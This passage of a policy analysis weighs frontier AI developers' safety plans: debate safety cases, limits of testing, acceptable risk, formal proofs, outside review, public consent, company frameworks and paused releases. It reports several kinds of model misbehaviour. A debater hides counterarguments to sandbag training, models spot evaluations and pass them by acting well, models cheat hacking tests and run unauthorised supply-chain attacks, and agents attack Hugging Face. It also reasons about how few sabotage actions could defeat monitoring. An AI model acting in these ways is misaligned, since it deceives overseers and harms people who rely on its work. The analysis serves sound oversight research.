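People couldn't reliably check the work of such a system, so the developer trains it through debate. One copy of the system defends an answer by breaking it into smaller claims, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be true. They follow one line of argument until it reaches a claim simple enough for a human, or a program that imitates one, to judge. The verdict determines which copy is rewarded. The developer hopes that lying will lose, because a good opponent will steer the debate towards the lie.

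The top claim depends on four others.

| What the developer has to show | Evidence proposed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The AI has learned to debate about as well as it can | A proof that good enough debaters can exist; signs that further training brings little improvement | A way to rule out that the AI is avoiding good strategies on purpose |
| An AI that debates well rarely gives wrong answers | A proof that a short debate gives the same verdict as an exhaustive one; trials with human judges | Evidence that small errors don't change the verdict, and that judges have no shared blind spots |
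| Its error rate stays low once it is in use | Retraining that continues throughout its use | A substitute for settings where a few errors could be disastrous |
| A few errors can't add up to a disaster | Experts' analysis of how sabotage could work; a count of the bad actions it would take | Assurance that separate runs can't cooperate, and that checkers would catch subtle sabotage |

The biggest gap is in the support for the first claim. Training strengthens only the behaviour that an AI tries out. An AI that wanted to hide a counterargument could avoid ever using it, so training would never reward its use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues have several ideas for detecting this but say that nobody yet knows how to do it reliably. They also assume that this kind of withholding is the main way training could go wrong, but they call that assumption "mostly a hunch" and leave the space for evidence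 blank.

Under the second claim, the danger is an argument whose flaw neither debater can find in a reasonable time, like one bad line in a thousand-page proof. A newer form of debate aims to stop debaters from gaining by such arguments, but it works only if small changes in the probability estimates wouldn't change the verdict. The space for evidence of this is also blank. In experiments, debate has helped judges who had less information than the debaters, but so far it hasn't clearly helped when the debaters had little or no extra information.

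The fourth claim is partly arithmetic. Suppose the AI takes 1,000 actions in a run and about 1% of them, or ten, are bad. A cautious developer assumes that the AI will choose those ten as cleverly as possible. The company is fairly safe if faking a convincing result takes 200 bad actions, but the case fails if it takes only five. The resets between runs also have to work, because 20 runs that could coordinate would have 200 bad actions between them.

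Buhl, Pfau and colleagues conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". It also covers only a setting where a few mistakes do little damage, which they don't expect to be true of the most dangerous superhuman systems. The sketch is valuable because they are open about what evidence is missing, so a critic can ask for it. That is much harder to do with a general assurance that a company takes safety seriously.

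### What clean tests can show

A developer might hope to avoid all this by testing the system a great many times. If it fails with probability *p* on each use, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this equal to 5%. The answer is about

*p* = 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 10,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.0003, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests can't show that.

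This is good enough if a failure means getting a date wrong. For catastrophes, Buhl, Sett and colleagues give an illustrative limit of a one-in-ten-million chance per year that a system causes an event killing at least 1,000 people. If people use the system a billion times a year, the risk from each use has to be below 10⁻¹⁶. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 × 10¹⁶ tests without a failure, or about 950 years at a million tests a second.

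In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) worked through the same problem for aircraft. Regulators wanted critical systems in airliners to fail catastrophically less than once per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini thought this was sensible, since it still allowed about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But they showed that someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for *t* hours without failing should give it only a 50% chance of running for another *t*. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, that person would have to watch it for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

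Someone who begins with more confidence needs less testing, but then most of the final confidence comes from what they already believed. In one of their examples, an observer who wants even odds of a million hours without failure, but is willing to test for only a thousand, has to more or less believe the conclusion before testing starts.

A good record with earlier products doesn't help much either. Littlewood and Strigini applied Laplace's rule, which forecasters have also tried on AGI, to methods of building software. After ten successes in ten attempts, the rule gives the next attempt an 11/12 chance of success, or about an 8% risk of failure. A company that has released ten harmless models can claim a risk of roughly 8% for its eleventh, but only if the eleventh resembles the others, which a much more capable model doesn't.

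When *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) returned to the subject, computers had become so cheap that engineers could run enormous numbers of simulated tests, so the doubt shifted to whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program that marked the results could be trusted. AI developers face the same doubt, since they can also run millions of tests in simulated offices and computer networks.

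All these calculations assume that the tests are a fair sample of real use. Clymer and colleagues give ordinary reasons why they might not be. Millions of users will together try harder than any team of testers to get around a model's safeguards, and an input too rare to appear in testing may still turn up in a billion uses.

The assumption fails much more badly if the model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a model does something terrible in one real use out of 1,000, but recognises 99% of tests and behaves well in those. Over 10,000 tests, its expected number of failures is 0.1, so it has a 90% chance of a perfect record. Testers who saw that record would conclude that it fails at most 0.03% of the time, when the true rate is 0.1%. A model that couldn't recognise tests would have had about one chance in 22,000 of passing them all. This scenario is plausible because Anthropic's Claude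 Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Opus 4.5 could both tell evaluations from real use.

Models can also distort tests of their abilities. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. Two months later, it found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. A bad result like that is much stronger evidence than a good one, because a model has little reason to fake it, but only good results can support a decision to go ahead.

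### How much risk is acceptable

Clymer and colleagues suggest, as an example, that putting a system into use should carry less than a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, meaning something like thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. If ten companies each released three models a year at this limit, the chance of at least one catastrophe would add up to about 3% a year (1 − 0.999³⁰). The example from Buhl, Sett and colleagues is about 10,000 times stricter. Neither group claims to have derived its number, though both are right that somebody has to choose one.

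Other industries offer some guidance. Aviation regulators rate risks on five levels of likelihood and five of severity, and require the worst outcomes to be the least likely. Britain's Health and Safety Executive generally considers an industrial activity intolerable if it exposes a member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was 5% on one wording of the question. Spread over 20 years, that is 1 in 400 a year, or 25 times the British limit, which wasn't designed for a risk that could kill everybody at once.

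Below that limit, British law requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding precautions until the burden of the next one would far outweigh its benefit. Feakins and colleagues recommend this principle for AI, because the usual method of multiplying likelihood by severity fails when the severity is effectively infinite. But the principle requires people to agree on how great a burden each precaution is, so applying it to AGI would mostly reproduce the existing disagreement over delay. Bostrom counts everyone who dies during a delay as part of its burden, while Yudkowsky and Soares think any delay is a small burden compared with extinction.

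Scher and colleagues argue that accepting a 10% risk of extinction is wholly inconsistent with the strict precautions people take against other dangers, such as nuclear accidents, which are far less likely and would kill far fewer people. Bostrom could reply that industrial safety limits protect people who would be fine without the power station, while the patient in his surgery comparison would not be fine without the operation. But a surgeon can tell a patient how many people have died in the same operation, and nobody has such figures for superintelligence.

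A strict limit can also be useless if nobody can show that a system meets it. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 1993 that aviation officials set a very demanding standard, found that they couldn't verify it, and then approved systems by a weaker method. According to their 2011 article, regulators have two honest alternatives. They can refuse to approve the system, or they can openly accept a higher risk, at least at first, as a social and political decision instead of overstating the technical evidence.

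### Proof instead of testing

Unlike testing, a mathematical proof could in principle cover infinitely many cases and hold whether or not the AI knows that someone is watching. In 2024 Dalrymple, Tegmark, Bengio and others proposed an approach called "guaranteed safe AI". It requires a mathematical model of the part of the world that the AI can affect, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a program that checks a proof that the AI will produce only acceptable outcomes. For an AI that runs a power grid, the model would describe the power stations and cables, and the proof would show that no instruction the AI could send would overload them.

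Littlewood and Strigini had already identified one difficulty with proofs about software, which is that the proofs can contain mistakes. They correctly expected better techniques to reduce this problem. AI can now prove famous open theorems, so finding proofs may soon be the easy part.

Their deeper objection was that a proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. A proof about power stations and cables doesn't cover an AI that persuades an engineer to switch off an alarm, unless somebody put the engineers in the model. Bridge builders allow for errors in their models by making everything stronger than the calculations require. Software has no obvious equivalent, since it tends to fail from an odd combination of events rather than too much load. Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might eventually give almost complete assurance for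 small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they couldn't name any. Feakins and colleagues doubt that these methods can cope with large neural networks.

Supporters reasonably answer that last doubt by saying that nobody has to prove anything about the network itself if a much simpler program checks each action the network proposes and blocks any it can't prove safe. This could work well for a power grid, but it is hard to see how it would work for an AI that gives political advice or designs medicines, because nobody can define mathematically everything that would count as harm. Proofs are more likely to support particular steps of a safety case, as they would in the debate example, than to replace the whole case.

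### Independent review

The people who write a safety case usually want to release the system. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals its developers don't share. The company argued that to cause such harm, an AI would need both a good understanding of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans, and that tests showed the model lacked the necessary abilities.

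*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review by six outsiders, led by Stephen Barrett, who spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually clear argument but found that it never defined "severe harm". It also covered "internal deployment" without saying whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide anything. They also noted that developers want models to understand their own situation, because this makes the models more useful, so DeepMind would be working to undermine its own argument that its models are unable to scheme.

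The reviewers disputed the idea that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Nobody was hiding anything in either case. Knight Capital is the weaker example because its loss fell below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which was $1 billion, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. But the CrowdStrike failure is enough to support their point that one change through a trusted channel can do enormous damage under ordinary supervision.

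Clymer and colleagues want to go further and have outside experts paid to write a "risk case", the strongest argument that the system is dangerous, so that regulators can hear both sides as a court does. Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the people who invented risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. That history is a reason to be careful with risk cases, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about motives. Outsiders also need access to the evidence, whichever format is used. DeepMind's reviewers worked mostly from published documents, and METR couldn't publish most of the evidence it found most informative at Anthropic.

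A further problem for reviewers is that AI can now write a long and convincing safety case that nobody at the company understands. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that decision-makers should have to show that they can explain the case, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They should also identify its simplifications and say why each is close enough to the truth for the decision at hand. Bostrom's assumption that 2.5% of people die each year would be a good simplification to examine in this way, because it distorts his advice about short waits.

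Barrett and colleagues applied their method to a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI programmer, and to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They report that it could be used on both, which suggests that critics of AGI can be held to the same standard as its builders. They haven't yet tried their tests on anyone who makes such decisions.

### Public consent

A plan could pass every technical review and still impose a risk on eight billion people who never agreed to it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, as quoted by Scher and colleagues, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people signed the statement.

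The statement puts the burden of proof on the builders but doesn't say how to tell when they have met it. Someone would have to decide which scientists count and how many can disagree before a consensus stops being broad. If a handful of dissenters could block consensus forever, the condition would amount to a permanent ban. At present the vagueness makes no difference, because experts disagree too widely about the danger to meet any definition of consensus.

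The institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults alongside the statement. In it, 64% said superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, and 5% supported fast, unregulated development. Chance could shift the 64% by about two percentage points. The wording could shift it much more, since few people would say they want a technology before it has been shown to be safe, and the institute campaigns on the issue. Americans are also only about 4% of the people who would bear the risk. Even so, the result is far from strong public buy-in.

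A poll is a poor substitute for consent, however. An individual can't refuse to live in a world with superintelligence the way a patient can refuse surgery, so consent would have to come through elections and legislatures, after people had heard an honest account of the danger. Consent alone isn't enough, because a majority can agree to something reckless. If builders need public support, people who want a long halt need it too.

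### Tests for any plan

These standards lead to a short list of tests, which apply to plans for stopping AGI as much as to plans for building it.

1. **It defines its terms.** A developer has to name the system, its uses and the outcomes that would count as unacceptable. Someone who wants a halt has to say exactly which work would stop.
2. **It gives a number for the risk it accepts.** A developer's figure should take account of everyone else who is releasing models. The figure for a halt should include the deaths and the other dangers that come with waiting.
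3. **It shows the evidence for each step** and leaves a visible gap where there is none.
4. **It still works if someone is trying to defeat it.** A safety plan has to survive an AI that knows when people are testing it, and a ban has to survive a government that signs and then cheats.
5. **It names the observations that would change it.** Developers should say in advance what would make them stop, and supporters of a halt should say what would make them lift it.
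6. **Outsiders can check it**, with access to the evidence and no stake in the answer.
7. **The people who bear the risk can refuse it**, through institutions that have the power to say no.

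## The developers' plans for building AGI safely

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first safety framework, a policy that ties danger thresholds to tests, safeguards and decisions about whether to proceed. Eleven other companies have since adopted one, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these frameworks for their own rules. The frameworks, together with a few essays and research papers, are the closest thing the industry has to a plan for building AGI safely.

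### The procedure they share

The leading developers all follow much the same steps. For biological weapons, they work like this:

1. The company names an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone with an undergraduate science degree to make a biological weapon.
2. Staff test new models for that ability.
3. If a model has it, or nobody can rule it out, the company adds safeguards. These include programs that block dangerous requests, and security to stop anyone stealing the model's weights, the numbers that training produced.
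4. Executives decide whether the safeguards are good enough to continue training the model or to release it.
5. The company uses its new models to do more of the research on alignment, hoping to have better methods before the next model arrives.

Testing a model against thresholds can reveal that it has become dangerous, but the company still needs a way to make it safe. Blocking dangerous requests works against malicious users but does little about a superintelligence with goals of its own. The companies mostly rely on AI to do the alignment research needed to solve that problem.

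OpenAI adopted this idea openly in 2023, when it set up a "Superalignment" team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) explains that the team gave itself four years to solve alignment for superintelligence. The team planned to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. Both men left OpenAI in May 2024 and the company dissolved the team, but the idea survived. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) found that AI agents can already reduce alignment failures that a benchmark can measure. The paper distinguishes this from research that people find hard to supervise, where a human judge can miss an AI's mistakes. Aligning a superintelligence would involve a great deal of that harder research.

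### OpenAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of ability: making biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and improving AI. Each has two thresholds, "high" and "critical". A model at the high level could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the critical level could open new routes to harm, so OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it. The company had not yet worked out what safeguards would be adequate at the critical level, and the framework required it to halt development of any such model until it did.

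In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the critical level for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that the company was also rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were hypothetical. That is a good reason to update it, but a company isn't bound by a threshold if it can change it just as a model reaches it.

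The framework is mainly about dangerous abilities. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki discusses how OpenAI hopes to give its models good intentions and divides alignment into two parts. Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to achieve the goal people give it. Value alignment is whether it holds to general principles and acts reasonably when its instructions conflict or its situation is unfamiliar. An agent asked to find the answer to a test question might break into the examiner's computer, which would show goal alignment but not value alignment. Pachocki thinks value alignment matters more in the long run.

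He describes two ways of training for it. Developers can reward a model for behaving well, usually by having another AI judge its actions against a written set of principles. This works well on average, but it depends on the model applying the lesson to situations that never came up in training. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face followed a rule against manipulating people but violated the spirit of their training in other ways. Developers can also draw on what a model has absorbed from human writing, for example by training it on texts chosen to encourage good behaviour. But later training on very hard tasks can teach the model to bend its decent-sounding reasoning to justify whatever gets the task done. Pachocki thinks this probably happened in recent hacking incidents involving another company's model.

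Pachocki says Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but he warns that alignment may not improve fast enough to keep ahead of intelligence. OpenAI has checked its models mainly through reasoning monitoring, which means reading the step-by-step text a model writes before it answers. Pachocki says the company can depend on this less and less.

OpenAI's answer to these problems is to automate the research. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. By March 2028 it wants an automated AI researcher that can choose its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. It admitted it doesn't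 yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

In his essay, Pachocki says OpenAI is concentrating on recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but he doesn't think the research community should greatly accelerate in the short term. He wants people to remain part of the process and says OpenAI will unilaterally hold back further scaling "as needed", but he doesn't specify how confident the company would have to be in a system's safety to continue. He also wants governments to turn the companies' frameworks into mandatory standards, which outside auditors could help enforce. Axios quoted New York legislator Alex Bores, who pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states.

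### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks every leading developer should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its current blocks on dangerous requests and its security | Make a strong case that neither users nor thieves could easily do this with the model |
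| AI replaces the rare experts needed to design new ones | Apply the same protections to more kinds of request | Make that case even for well-funded teams |
| AI with wide access could commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe likelier | Publish what it knows about its models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Make a strong case that the AI won't do so |
| AI automates or dramatically speeds up research, starting with AI research | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test alignment systematically | Make a strong case that outsiders, employees and the AI itself are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

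The right-hand column contains the real safety standard. Anthropic expects to meet it for known weapons and for sabotage but doesn't promise to. For AI that automates research, the company says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced". Anthropic is in effect asking developers for a safety case, but it doesn't specify which tests or safeguards would make one strong enough, because it thinks the technology is changing too fast to say.

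The threshold for AI research is the most precisely defined. A company's models reach it if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers for no more than five times the cost. They also reach it if AI progress doubles in speed, so that two years' progress happens in one, and automation is a plausible cause. For example, if developers normally use three times as much computation each year and make it three times as efficient, their effective computation grows 9-fold in a normal year and 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year at double speed.

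On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that a document dated one day earlier said the company's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, as Zinner reasonably notes. Anthropic has therefore reached the most advanced threshold in its policy, which has no separate threshold for superintelligence.

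The policy also requires a public risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the risks are acceptable. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, the board and a separate trust that oversees the company must also approve the report.

In the August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the danger from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review, the company also disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen requests for dangerous material. It kept its risk rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence than before, because its models had become too capable for its most concrete tests.

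Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on misalignment on eight claims. Much depends on the claim that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely. The term roughly means that a model has dangerous goals across most situations and nobody has noticed. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, its work with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of their alignment. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they could justify "very unlikely" if they don't share a flaw. But models that recognised when they were being tested could have misled Anthropic both in the current tests and in its experience of earlier models.

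If the claim is wrong, Anthropic thinks its other protections are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. To its credit, Anthropic acknowledges in the report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It also had Claude review the assessment, which is odd because the assessment is about whether Claude can be trusted.

Anthropic lists its remaining work in a public "roadmap" of goals, which it says are not hard commitments. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. The target was to do at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme, and the company finished almost three months early. It has also promised a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans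 AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). These projects are useful, but better protection against people who misuse a model doesn't solve the problem of aligning a superintelligence.

### Google DeepMind and the others

Google DeepMind has given the most detailed technical account of how it hopes to make AGI safe. In an April 2025 paper, Rohin Shah and colleagues at the company divided the dangers into misuse, misalignment, honest mistakes, and structural risks, in which many people and systems cause harm but no single one is at fault. They concentrated on misuse and misalignment.

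Google DeepMind's 2025 paper "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers should try to train an aligned model, with AI helping people to judge work they couldn't check alone. They should also assume that the training might have failed, and treat the model like an employee they don't trust by monitoring it and limiting what it can access. This is sensible because a failure in training then doesn't lead straight to a disaster.

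Shah and colleagues planned for AI about as good as the top 1% of skilled adults, and deliberately left much more powerful systems for later. They assumed that capabilities would rise fairly smoothly as developers added computation and research effort, which would let people test and revise the approach as they went. But they recognised that AI might speed up research, so even a smooth rise could happen very fast. METR found that AI has helped Anthropic improve its models nearly twice as fast as before, which weakens the case for leaving superintelligence until later.

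Google DeepMind sets out its thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework. In September 2025 it extended the framework to models that might stop people from directing them or shutting them down. It also began requiring safety case reviews before large-scale internal use of models that greatly accelerate AI research, because such models could do damage without being released to the public.

Other developers have published much less. Meta said in its 2025 framework that it would stop developing a model it judged to pose a critical risk of enabling catastrophic attacks, and it has since added provisions on loss of control. In its 2025 framework, xAI accepted a model for release if it was dishonest less than half the time on a particular test, which is a very lax standard for a system meant to become smarter than people. In China, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory helped write a detailed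 framework in 2025, but the commercial developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have disclosed far less about their plans.

### Seven reviewers' grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, compares nine companies. Seven reviewers graded them on 37 indicators in six categories, using public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies. The category most relevant to AGI, "existential safety", has four indicators.

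| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Anthropic got a B for governance and a B+ for openness with information, which raised its overall grade a lot. But a company can publish a great deal about its models without knowing how to control a superintelligence. The reviewers called the industry's efforts on existential safety "entirely inadequate". They also questioned the industry's reliance on reading models' reasoning and studying their internal workings, because "detection is not prevention".

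There are good reasons not to take the grades too literally. The institute campaigns against uncontrolled AI and chose both the criteria and the reviewers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that several of the reviewers, including the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell, are prominent voices on the dangers of advanced AI. Seven researchers who shared LeCun's views would have graded very differently. The method also favours companies that disclose a lot. Five of the nine companies answered the survey, and they got the five highest overall scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may have improved their grades.

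Mistral, a French developer that releases its models for anyone to download, complained that the index penalises this approach. It said customers can add the safety controls that suit them, and that it is risky to let a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone. The point about concentrated power is fair. But customers can also remove safeguards from an open model, so letting them choose their own controls is a weak answer to the worry about biological weapons.

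However, statements by the companies themselves also support the low grades for existential safety. OpenAI says it doesn't know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and Anthropic says it can't guarantee the safety of AI that automates research. A more lenient panel might have given them a C for admitting this, but their plans would still be unfinished.

### Promises to pause

The reviewers also complained that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. Anthropic's promise was the best known. In its original policy, which PC Gamer quoted, the company said its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

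Anthropic removed this commitment in February 2026. It argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if one stops while the rest continue, the least careful companies set the pace. It also argues that the company that stopped could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

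Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay can end once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the condition probably won't apply often. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, which leaves the decision to the company.

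Two other developers had already made their safeguards depend on what their rivals did. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if another company released a dangerous model without comparable protections, as long as OpenAI said so publicly and judged that the change wouldn't add much danger. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that it might not follow its own protocols unless others adopted similar ones.

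GovAI cautiously defended Anthropic's change, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't keep. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. Both are right, and the episode shows that outsiders can't treat any voluntary pledge as a safeguard, because the company can withdraw it just when keeping it would start to require a sacrifice.

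Amodei's broader defence is that a careful company can lead others to follow its example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes how this works in recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 supports his argument. But four leading companies have backed away from promises to pause, so competition can also weaken standards.

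In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each explained why a pause shouldn't be left to one company. OpenAI said democratic governments should ultimately make the rules. Anthropic argued that a single company's pause would only change who was in the lead. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic also said it would be good for the world to have the option of pausing. Quartz (2026) quoted Anthropic's warning that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". The ease of hiding them is a serious obstacle to a worldwide agreement, though it doesn't stop a company from slowing its own work.

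### The slowdowns of 2026

OpenAI slowed down alone that August, although Anthropic had always presented itself as the more cautious of the two. On Friday 14 August, Anthropic published its risk report and said its most capable models needed no pause as long as it kept to the safeguards described there. The following Tuesday, OpenAI said it was pausing some of its model work. It had also slowed the release of Astra because of the model's hacking ability. Altman said the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

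Anthropic had no plans to release an internal model it called Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. But the company said it regularly trained exploratory models that it never meant to release, so withholding this one wasn't much of a sacrifice. Its staff were already using Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data.

OpenAI's slowdown was brief. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, ten days after announcing the pause. Six days later, it released Astra, the first model it had rated as a critical danger for hacking. A short pause can still be useful. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that the aim should be to allow enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard,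 which need not mean a delay of fixed length. But it is hard for outsiders to judge whether a pause was long enough when the company is rewriting its standards during it.

Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's position in the autumn. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to at least January and had paused the general release of new frontier models. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay, and that moving staff to security work had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Nobody outside the company knows how serious these were. If many were serious, the delay was well worth it, and Anthropic's confidence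 in August looks premature.

Amodei also introduced a waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The wait is meant to keep Anthropic from immediately using each model to develop its successor. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, and to let a government agency lengthen it.

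Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates how little 14-day waiting periods would achieve. If it took six more generations of models to reach a point where Anthropic could no longer stop them, waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days in total. Amodei's preferred figures would add between 360 and 540 days. Häggström made up the six generations for the sake of argument. A waiting period might also do more good than its length suggests if people used it to examine the new model, though two weeks is very short for that.

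Häggström wants Anthropic to stop altogether, whatever OpenAI does. Amodei still opposes a full stop, partly because he believes people can build powerful AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The promise is important, but it depends on the judgement of people whose company has just sold shares to the public.

### What insiders say

Some of the harshest assessments of these plans come from people who work on them. Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. His resignation from Anthropic was in the news the week after Astra's release. He said OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing anyway because they believed no competitor would be as responsible.

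Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said that it still had no plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. According to Nolan, Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said researchers could push AI systems towards behaving better but had no reliable way to align them. Marks also said that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

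Hubinger's 10% is a personal guess, like every other estimate of this kind. His statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence is much stronger evidence, because he would know about such a plan if it existed. He still works there and has little reason to invent a weakness in his own department's work. The statement fits the company's policy, in which Anthropic asks for a strong argument that advanced AI is safe but doesn't claim to have one.

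Many people share these worries. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow the pace of automated AI research. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The sources said these models were difficult, and in some cases impossible, to contain or control even in internal tests. The sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how representative they are, and some thought the problem could be fixed.

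*Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) lists the options staff were debating: keep future models for internal use, sell narrower products with limited access, or stop training more powerful models. OpenAI responded to the Axios report by saying that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Anthropic is right, and this is a serious problem for both companies' plans. They intend their strongest models to do AI research in-house, where a misaligned system could interfere with the training of its successors and with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe.

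## Whether the safety methods in those plans work

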